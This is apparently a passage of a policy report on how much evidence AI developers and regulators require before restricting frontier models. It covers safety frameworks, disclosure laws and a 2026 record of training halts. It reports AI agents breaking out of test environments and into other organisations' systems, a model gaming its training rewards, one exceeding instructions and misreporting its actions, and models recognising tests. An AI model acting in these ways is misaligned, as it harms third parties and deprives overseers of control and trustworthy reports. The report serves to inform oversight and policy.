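| Anthropic | A model reaches a listed capability, such as significant help with biological weapons | A "strong argument" that the risk is contained, as a recommendation to the whole industry | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Safeguards and published risk reports; delay in two scenarios | Yes, the promises to delay depend on rivals |
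| OpenAI | "High" or "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | A judgement on all the evidence; in practice, failure to rule out the level has been enough | Leadership, advised by a Safety Advisory Group; a board committee oversees | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Yes, under conditions |
| Google DeepMind | Test results suggest that a model may reach a critical capability level | A safety case | Internal governance bodies | No broad release until they approve the case | Not plainly; Google says some measures need wide adoption to work fully |
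| Meta (2025 terms) | A model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, or give significant help towards one | An assessment against set threat scenarios | Company leaders | Stop development in the graver case; otherwise no release until the risk falls | Possibly, since an ability that rivals already offer is not unique |

None of the four companies gives a number for how sure its judges must be. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, says that the sections on safeguards generally state no level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". A company can interpret "strong argument" loosely, much as DuPont did with "reputable evidence".

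Anthropic has a serious defense of its vaguer rules, because it tried precise ones first. Its 2023 policy named specific tests and required them every three months. It also set a safety margin, a factor of six in effective computing power, so that the tests would give warning well before a model reached a dangerous level. After a year, Anthropic admitted on the web page where it records policy changes that it had committed several small breaches (Anthropic 2026). For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the margin, because nobody knew how to predict it with confidence. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the fixed tests with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold. The new rule was vaguer but in one way stricter, since passing a list of outdated tests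 would no longer be enough for a model to count as safe.

The vaguer a standard is, the more its outcome depends on who applies it, and all four companies leave the decision to insiders. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) reports that at Google, bodies such as the AGI Safety Council approve the response when a model sets off an early warning. Google DeepMind (2025) added explicit decisions about whether a risk is acceptable, and according to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, no model can go into broad use until an internal body has approved its safety case. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April 2026 revision, describes the revision as an improvement overall but with a thin section on governance and limited outside accountability. Anthropic guarantees outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model able to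 automate AI research *and* the public version leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, can also demand a review and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic thinks third parties should eventually decide which safety arguments are adequate across the industry.

According to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), the company may change its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without similar protections. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened. It would also have to announce the change, judge that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

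### When a company cannot rule a danger out

Anthropic first applied its stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company said it had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold for helping people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force allowed the weaker safeguards only if a model was sufficiently far from the threshold, so doubt was enough to require the upgrade. The ASL-3 measures included tighter security against theft of the model and classifiers, which are programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers.

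In July 2025, OpenAI gave a precautionary High rating in biology and chemistry to ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026, it did the same in cybersecurity for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, again without definitive evidence.

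A High rating of this kind means that the company could not rule out the danger. It does not prove that the model was dangerous, and the absence of a disaster does not make it a false alarm. In all three cases the company released the model when it announced the safeguards, so evidence that fell short of proof changed how the company sold the product but did not stop it from selling it.

The consequences are larger at OpenAI's Critical level, where safeguards must cover a model still in development. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company reached that conclusion the previous night, after several days of internal tests and advice from experts.

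The rule-out standard becomes harder to apply as models improve, because they begin to pass tests that earlier models failed, and those failures were the evidence that the models were harmless. If the safeguards are easy to apply, a company can use them on every new model. If crossing the next threshold would bring burdensome duties, the company has a reason to be more certain than its evidence allows. Anthropic faced this problem in February 2026 with a threshold for automating AI research. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

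That reasoning is weaker than Anthropic's reasoning for Opus 4, when its inability to rule out a crossing was enough to decide the question. A crossing would have required the company to identify the main risks from a model with harmful goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic partly made up for this by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, because it had promised one for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

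### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Until 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that unconditional pledge. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

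Anthropic's main reason is that the risk to society depends on every developer. If a careful company stopped while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would determine the pace of development, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

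Anthropic's argument is about *e*, the term in the action threshold for the share of the risk that acting removes. If three developers each contribute a third of the risk, a pause by one removes at most a third, and less if its customers move to the other two. If those two are much more dangerous, a pause could increase the total risk. The argument is coherent, but it depends on how much safer Anthropic's models are than the alternatives, and Anthropic has an interest in the answer.

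Anthropic still promises to delay in two scenarios, both limited to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

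Neither promise applies if one serious competitor has a comparable model and poor safeguards, or if a model's only dangerous ability is to help make weapons. Both also require good evidence about other companies' unreleased work, which Anthropic admits it will often lack. Under the old pledge, doubt about Anthropic's safeguards was a reason to stop, whereas now Anthropic has no obligation to delay if it is unsure of its rivals' plans. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so, but it did not commit to pausing.

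Whether the promises to delay apply depends on the definition of automated AI research. A model meets the definition if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The definition is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of AI's own contribution. In July 2026 Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI systems' research only made up for a chip shortage that would otherwise have halved the pace of progress. Progress would then be twice as fast as it would have been without the AI systems, but no faster than before the shortage. Anthropic argued that the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway acceleration, and that in this case the old trend might continue. The promises to delay would therefore not apply, even though AI systems would be responsible for half of all progress.

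In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) gave a personal defence of the policy change on the day Anthropic announced it. He expected some people to be upset at the loss of "hard commitments", but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, so the old pledge was weaker than many readers had supposed.

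The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group, worried that other companies might use Anthropic's policy change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI nevertheless preferred honesty about constraints to "commitments that won't be followed in practice". That is persuasive if Anthropic would have abandoned the pledge as soon as it became costly. But a pledge can also help before then, because a team that expects to have to stop works harder to finish the safeguards in time. Anthropic describes this pressure as a past success of its policy and hopes to preserve it with a published roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public targets rather than hard commitments.

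Anthropic also agreed to publish a risk report every three to six months. In it, the company must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models make its own contribution look small. If the comparison with rivals plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. GovAI values these reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

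### Significant help that falls short of the threshold

In June 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a document of test results and safety findings, for its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced people seeking to do harm with chemical or biological weapons, but found that the model had not crossed CB-2, the threshold for *novel* weapons of this kind.

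The two findings are consistent because CB-2 requires more than significant help. Under the definition in force since 26 May 2026, a model has to "functionally substitute for" scarce expertise. For example, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities would have to be able to use the model to design and deploy a new weapon from start to finish, without recruiting the specialist they would otherwise need, one of perhaps a few hundred world leaders in the field. The weapon would also have to be able to cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

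Suppose, using invented figures, that such a team had a 2% chance of success alone, 8% with the model and 30% with a leading specialist. The model would quadruple the team's chance of success but still be no substitute for the specialist. If success would kill millions of people, the six extra percentage points matter a great deal. CB-2 compares the model with an expert, whereas a decision about safeguards depends on how much harm the model adds.

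An earlier version of the policy might have given a different result. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons development of moderately resourced state programmes. Significant help for well-resourced actors comes much closer to meeting that threshold, though whether it did would still depend on whether those actors resembled a state programme.

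Anthropic revised the CB-2 definition two weeks before it published the system card, and said the change was meant to track the threat more closely. The company was probably already testing Mythos 5, so it could have changed the definition to get the answer it wanted, but it could also have learned from testing that the old definition measured the wrong thing. An outside reviewer could help to separate these explanations by applying both definitions to the same results.

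If Mythos 5 had crossed the CB-2 threshold, Anthropic's plan would have required the company to apply safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses and to advise policymakers on the most worrying threats, but not to withhold the model. The recommendation to the industry is much more demanding. A developer should make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing it. The evidence of uplift is directly relevant to that argument, but under the recommendation a developer has to make it only once a model has crossed the threshold.

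### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September 2026, after a summer in which its agents had broken out of test environments, OpenAI proposed applying a stricter standard earlier in a model's life. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing" any run of reinforcement learning on a frontier model, a stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and an automatic grader rewards success. OpenAI hoped that this documentation would eventually meet the standard of a safety case, but called that an "aspirational north star" and doubted that arguments about AI could soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

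Under OpenAI's training safety guidelines, a team has to explain how it will discourage bad behaviour in training, contain the model and monitor it. Someone outside the team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report, which the team has to answer. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the senior reviewers include a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody responds in time to a high-priority alert during training, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI would also need a plan to halt all affected runs if a new discovery undermined the safety case.

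The veto has the opposite effect to repeating a failed test until the product passes, because each added reviewer makes approval less likely. If each of three reviewers independently had an even chance of spotting a fatal flaw, at least one would spot it 87.5% of the time. If each also had a 10% chance of objecting to a sound plan, together they would block about 27% of sound plans. In practice, the protection would be weaker because all three would read the same documents and work for a company that wants the model.

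OpenAI also addressed the problem that a model that recognises a test may behave well only while the test lasts, which makes its good behaviour weaker evidence of how it will act elsewhere. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the company wants developers to track this recognition and set levels at which it blocks further progress. The company also wants the graders that reward a model to be unable to see its written reasoning, since rewarding the reasoning could teach the model to hide its intentions. The September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models inside the company or by customers. The blogger Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure that the guidelines would be enough but thought that fully implementing them would be a great advance.

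By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. On 16 November it had signed agreements with four outside assessors to complement the safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will test specific claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind any attempt. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that they would have less access than Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged.

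On 1 December Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed extending the idea to the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a plan in which developers would agree on a series of capability limits and show that they had adequate safeguards before a model passed each one. Shared limits would address Anthropic's worry about stopping alone, but OpenAI did not say who would enforce them. It suggested basing them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next words of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and do not reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. If the limits relied on perplexity alone, a model could become much more capable without its developer having to show adequate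 safeguards.

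## How much evidence AI regulation should require

A government can bind every AI company at once, and it doesn't depend on their models for revenue. But many governments plan to build a large AI industry, and a warning of catastrophe can conflict with that plan much as it conflicts with a company's launch date. The companies also know far more about the technology than the officials who have to write the rules.

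*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an *evidence dilemma*. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench rules that don't work or even do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious damage.

The strength of the evidence also varies by risk. Researchers have good data on harms from AI-generated media and on weaknesses in computer security, but they rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory to assess dangers that depend on future AI abilities. A government that regulated only documented harms could therefore act against fake images but not against a much larger danger that had not yet caused harm.

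Bengio's team recommends no policy in its assessment, but several members have argued about policy elsewhere. They include Rishi Bommasani, Stephen Casper and Sayash Kapoor, who helped write the assessment, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser. They disagree mainly about what a government may do before it has better evidence.

### Policy that produces evidence

Bommasani, Narayanan and 18 co-authors argued in July 2025 that governments can use policy to produce evidence faster, rather than waiting for it. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, require large developers to disclose more about their safety practices, and monitor harms after release. They also wanted legal protection for outside researchers, who often have to bypass a model's safeguards to measure how easily people can misuse it. Doing so usually breaks the developer's terms of service and can lead to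 a ban or a lawsuit.

A government has to decide what counts as evidence before it can demand any. Bommasani et al. point out that health officials usually want randomised trials or data on patient outcomes, whereas economic officials also use theory and forecasts. There is almost no evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe by the health standard, but there is a fair amount by the economic one, though people disagree about its quality.

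The group also proposed that governments agree in advance which findings would trigger which responses, as developers' safety frameworks try to do. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, supported such "if-then" rules, arguing that people who disagree about where AI is heading can accept the same rule because it imposes little until a dangerous ability appears. It also argued for passing the law early. If legislation takes 24 months, a government that starts drafting when a model reaches the threshold will have no rule during that time.

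An if-then rule fails if nobody notices that a model has met the condition. Bengio and colleagues think this could happen because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A regulator who relies on such a rule needs sources of information besides tests, such as incident reports and reports from employees.

### Tobacco, fossil fuels and saccharin

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued in 2025 that a high standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. Developers control the models and much of the computing power that researchers need, and they choose which of their own findings to publish. If few of the people able to study a risk have a reason to do so, the evidence for it will stay weak even if the risk is large.

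Companies have called for more research to delay regulation before, as tobacco companies did in about 1965 and fossil fuel companies did in about 1985. S. J. Green, once head of research at British American Tobacco, later described a demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay".

The tobacco case shows why it matters who judges the evidence, not how much evidence a regulator should require. By 1964 the US Surgeon General's advisers had reviewed thousands of studies and concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men and that average smokers had nine to ten times the risk of non-smokers. That evidence would have met a demanding standard, but the companies denied that it did. With AI catastrophes, by contrast, much of the evidence doesn't yet exist.

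Fossil fuels are a closer match. In 1985 scientists predicted global warming but could not yet show that human activity had changed the climate. Exxon's own scientists had made projections that proved accurate, while the company publicly stressed the uncertainty. A government that insisted on observed damage would have waited about another decade for the first reasonably clear signs of human influence, while greenhouse gases kept accumulating.

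Both precedents come from a list of cases where the danger was real. In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed to ban the sweetener saccharin because it had caused bladder tumours in rats. Manufacturers said the evidence was too weak. Congress blocked the ban but required a warning label and more research. Scientists later found that the tumours arose through a process that doesn't apply to people, and in 2000 the government removed saccharin from its list of suspected carcinogens. Companies ask for more proof whether or not their product is dangerous, so a regulator can learn almost nothing about the danger from the request.

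AI developers also differ from cigarette makers in that some publicise the dangers of their own products. Their evidence can still be biased, because a company may hide a risk that would delay a product or exaggerate one that makes its technology look powerful. The regulator therefore needs information that the company did not select.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested one way industry might control what officials know. US agencies invite written comments on proposed rules, and the team extracted the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters. Universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited significantly more research and law. The team found little support for the idea that companies capture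 regulation through public comments alone.

This is evidence against one version of the worry, in which companies overwhelm officials with technical material. It doesn't address the version that Casper's group cares about most, in which developers influence what research exists for universities to cite. Tran and colleagues also measured what commenters cited rather than what persuaded officials, and their data don't cover private lobbying.

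### Estimates nobody can check

In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. There are no comparable past events from which to estimate the risk, as an insurer estimates the risk of a house fire, and no accepted theory from which to calculate it, as astronomers calculate the path of an asteroid. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement. Good forecasters earn their reputation on common events, which is little evidence of their skill at predicting an unprecedented one.

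In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, put it at 0.38%. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap.

The disagreement between the two figures matters only for measures whose probability thresholds lie between them. Both figures support a measure that is worthwhile whenever the probability exceeds 0.1%, and neither supports one that needs 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that both figures may be wrong by a factor of a hundred, which would make the range of doubtful measures much wider. They also hold that a government has to justify restrictions to citizens who don't share the forecasters' assumptions, which is hard to do with a number that nobody can check.

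They prefer measures that build *resilience*, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source. Better security for hospital computers, for instance, protects patients from human criminals as well as from AI. In the action threshold, any benefit B that a measure brings regardless of AI comes off its cost, so the threshold becomes

p > (C − B) / (eL).

Suppose the security programme costs $10 billion and prevents $9 billion of ordinary crime. Only the remaining $1 billion has to be justified by AI risk, so the threshold for p falls to a tenth of what it would have been. If the ordinary benefits cover the whole cost, the programme is justified without an estimate of p.

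The weakness of the approach is that a defence against one danger may do nothing about another. Secure hospitals would not help much if people lost control of a highly capable system. Some decisions also can't wait for society to adapt. Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can take back an *open-weight* model, one whose internal parameters the developer has released for anyone to download. Narayanan and Kapoor do favour policies that reduce uncertainty, including incident reporting, so they are close to Casper's group on disclosure.

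### Why disclosure needs less proof than a halt

Casper's group distinguishes *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from *process* regulation, which governs how they go about it. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. For process rules, they argue, it is a reason to hurry, because the rules will supply some of the missing knowledge. They list 15 goals:

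| Purpose | Regulatory goals |
|---|---|
| Give the government expertise and an overview | Public AI institutes; registration of models; basic facts about each model; records of computing power |
| Find the risks | Internal risk assessments; independent assessments; monitoring after release; incident reports |
| Record the precautions | Plans to reduce risk; security measures; shutdown procedures |
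| Let others check | Access to documents; comparison of developers' documents in court; protection for whistleblowers; labels on AI-generated content |

In February 2025 they judged that the European Union had fully adopted most of these goals and that the United States had fully adopted only one, a public AI institute.

The arithmetic supports their distinction. In the last section's example, safeguards that cost $20 million and prevented an expected $500 million of harm from a dangerous model were worthwhile above a 4% chance that the model was dangerous, and cancelling it only above 60%. Now suppose that a law requires the developer to test the model and report the results, at a cost of $1 million. The reports lead a regulator to order the $20 million safeguards for 80% of dangerous models and, by mistake, for 5% of harmless ones. If q is the chance that a model is dangerous, the law is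 worthwhile, in millions of dollars, when

0.8 × (500 − 20) × q > 1 + 0.05 × 20 × (1 − q).

This holds for any q above about 0.5%. The reporting duty is therefore justified at about an eighth of the probability required for imposing the safeguards on every model, and at less than a hundredth of the probability required for a halt.

But disclosure helps only if someone acts on it. If officials can't order safeguards or don't read the reports, the law costs $1 million per model and brings no benefit unless customers, insurers or courts react. A duty to disclose takes little evidence to justify partly because it postpones the hard decision about how to respond.

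A badly designed disclosure duty could reduce the amount of evidence. Companies already have a reason not to write down dangers, because a plaintiff's lawyer may show the document to a jury. If the law requires a developer to disclose only what it knows, the developer can avoid having to disclose dangers by not testing for them. The law also has to require the tests and give outsiders enough access to notice when the tests are superficial.

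Critics also fear that disclosure requirements will lead to heavier regulation. Casper's group answers that if they do, the information will have persuaded legislators, which is how evidence-based policy should work. But a weak disclosure law can also satisfy the demand for action while preventing anything more effective, and this risk deserves as much attention. In 1965, Congress required a mild health warning on cigarette packets and barred states from requiring a stronger one.

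### From a veto to four disclosure laws

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write and follow safety plans, hire auditors and be able to shut their models down. It would also have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties.

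Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before regulating AI, but said that regulation should rest on empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading. His main objection was that the bill selected models by cost and size instead of by how people used them. He argued that this would burden harmless uses of large models and exempt smaller models that might be just as dangerous, which could give the public a false sense of security.

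Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argued that evidence should include, as well as observed harm, modelling, simulation and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail. It also stressed that early choices can be hard to undo.

In September 2025 Newsom signed a different bill, SB 53. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models when they release them, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects whistleblowers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, but it gives no agency the power to block a release.

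SB 53 also selects models by the computing power used to train them, so Newsom's objection to size can't fully explain why he signed one bill and vetoed the other. The bills differ more in the duties they impose, because SB 53 left out the vetoed bill's ban on risky releases, compulsory audits and shutdown requirement. New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law, which closely follows California's, dropped that ban but kept the duties to publish safety plans and report incidents. Illinois has since imposed similar duties.

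Legislators did not necessarily calculate how much proof each duty needs. Companies fight a disclosure rule less hard than a ban, which would lead to the same result as such a calculation. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law, which xAI and the US Justice Department had challenged in court, with one based on notices. The privacy group EPIC said that this removed many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

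The European Union's AI Act goes further and matches some of its powers to the evidence. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can ask for documents without first showing that a model is dangerous, and can evaluate the model itself if the documents don't settle the matter. If its evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, it can request measures to reduce it. It can also request that a developer restrict or withdraw a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". That test is vaguer than the one for requesting risk-reduction measures, even though withdrawal is more severe, so the Commission or a court will have to decide how much evidence a withdrawal needs.

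### Washington's case for self-policing

The Trump administration places the burden of proof on anyone who wants compulsory rules. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, credits America's lead in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The order invites developers to share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before they give other partners access, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Sharing is voluntary, and Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order disclaims any authority to license AI models.

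On 29 September, after a summer in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House. They promised internal controls, independent audits and review by a committee of each company's board. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump said it was very hard for outsiders to "get into these models", and that agencies such as the FBI would catch those who misused them. The threat of being caught may deter criminals, but it offers little protection against a disaster that is irreversible or that nobody intended.

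Scott Kupor, who co-chairs the administration's AI task force, made a better argument to Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*. He said the worst course would be to assume "a static set of knowledge" and write rules that then had unintended consequences. This is the first half of the evidence dilemma and a strong objection to a law that fixes technical limits. It is much weaker against a duty to report, which would keep officials' knowledge from becoming static. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, who uses the same premise ("Three years is a lifetime in AI") to oppose a federal proposal that would stop states from making certain AI rules for three years.

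Kupor's other reason is that America needs to win the AI race. Trump likewise told Asian and Pacific leaders on 19 November that he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI, though he also said that its bad elements needed very careful management (Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026)). If a rival would overtake a country that paused, a pause would be very damaging and should require correspondingly strong evidence. A report on safety tests takes a developer little time, so the race is a poor reason to refuse it.

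The administration seems to accept that such information is useful. On 3 December, it agreed with the accord's signatories that the companies would hire external auditors by the end of the year and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These steps resemble several of the 15 goals, but the findings will go mainly to the companies' own boards. Curi reports that officials expect securities law to give the audits force. But securities law punishes companies for misleading investors, so a company that truthfully tells its investors about a grave danger to everyone else may comply fully.

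Supporters of a light national rule also rely on uncertain forecasts. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes a trade association's estimate that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the figure depends on the association's assumptions. A government that dismisses forecasts of catastrophe as speculative should be equally skeptical of this one.

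Congress may impose duties that the administration has not. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for requiring developers of the most advanced models to adopt risk-management frameworks. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers transparency, audits and incident reports. The original version would have barred states from adding duties in those areas, but in November one of the bill's sponsors proposed allowing more protective state laws.

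Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). If every member voted, Democrats would still need 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a presidential veto. Unless Trump signs a bill or many Republicans break with him, the default in the United States will remain a voluntary accord and state requirements.

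## What AI developers did when evidence threatened their plans

The United States has no binding federal rule, so AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether a warning is strong enough to stop work. In 2026 they disclosed enough of these decisions to compare them, and the table lists the main ones. "Discovery" is when someone found the evidence, sometimes well after the event.

| Developer and date | Evidence, and who found it | From discovery to action | What stopped | Who resumed it, and when |
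|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Signs that a model was gaming its rewards in training; Anthropic | A few days at most | Anthropic discarded three days of training | Anthropic, from an earlier saved version |
| Anthropic, April | Faulty training environments, arriving faster than staff could check them; Anthropic | Unclear | Changes to the environments | Anthropic, after about a month |
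| OpenAI, July | Its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test; Hugging Face | About a week until OpenAI named its agents as the cause | Some use of frontier models in research; some training | OpenAI, in stages; the largest run on 28 August |
| Anthropic, July | Its models broke into three organisations during tests; Anthropic | Unclear; it began looking after OpenAI's disclosure | Cyber evaluations; higher-risk training | Anthropic, mostly by 31 August |
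| OpenAI, 7 August | Tests could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra; OpenAI | One night | Astra work without the new safeguards | OpenAI, project by project; release from 3 September |
| Meta, by September | Safety and security concerns, by its chief executive's account | Unclear | Launch of a Muse model | Meta; date unclear |
| OpenAI, 20 September | A model in training reached the internet; OpenAI's monitor | About two and a half hours | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | OpenAI, on 1 October |
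| OpenAI, 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its instructions and misreported its actions; OpenAI | Unclear | The planned October release | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November |
| Anthropic, autumn | A judgement that security and alignment were not good enough for the next model; Anthropic | Unclear | The first stage of training; general release of new advanced models | Anthropic; training not before January |

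### Astra's Critical rating

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity if it can attack many well-protected systems without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It had already told the White House that it would delay the release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk before. Eleven days after the announcement, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that many Astra projects were still waiting to meet new security rules. It estimated that monitoring increased the computing power needed for the monitored work by about 20%.

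Further tests made the danger clearer. Astra got a perfect score on a public benchmark of known software flaws, but the answers might have been in its training data. So OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra did far better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led assessments, Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold, and it began releasing Astra two days later.

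OpenAI therefore relaxed its limits as the evidence of danger became stronger. This was consistent with its reasoning by September, when the decision depended on whether the safeguards would hold. But most of the published evidence for the safeguards came from OpenAI. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving prohibited cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, an attacker making eight attempts would have about an even chance of getting past the refusals if the attempts were independent, so OpenAI also screens requests with separate programs and watches riskier accounts.

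Another OpenAI test gave models a very hard task and the opportunity to attack the systems around it instead of solving it. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of cases and Astra in none. However, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The tests differed, so both results may be right, but the institute's finding is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of Astra as its "most aligned model to date".

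At first only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cyber work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also block some legitimate attempts to find and fix flaws. If the Critical rating was a false alarm, the limits needlessly hindered some people defending computer systems.

### Two halts after incidents

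In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their cyber skills. Greenblatt (2026), who helped investigate, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its systems were responsible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

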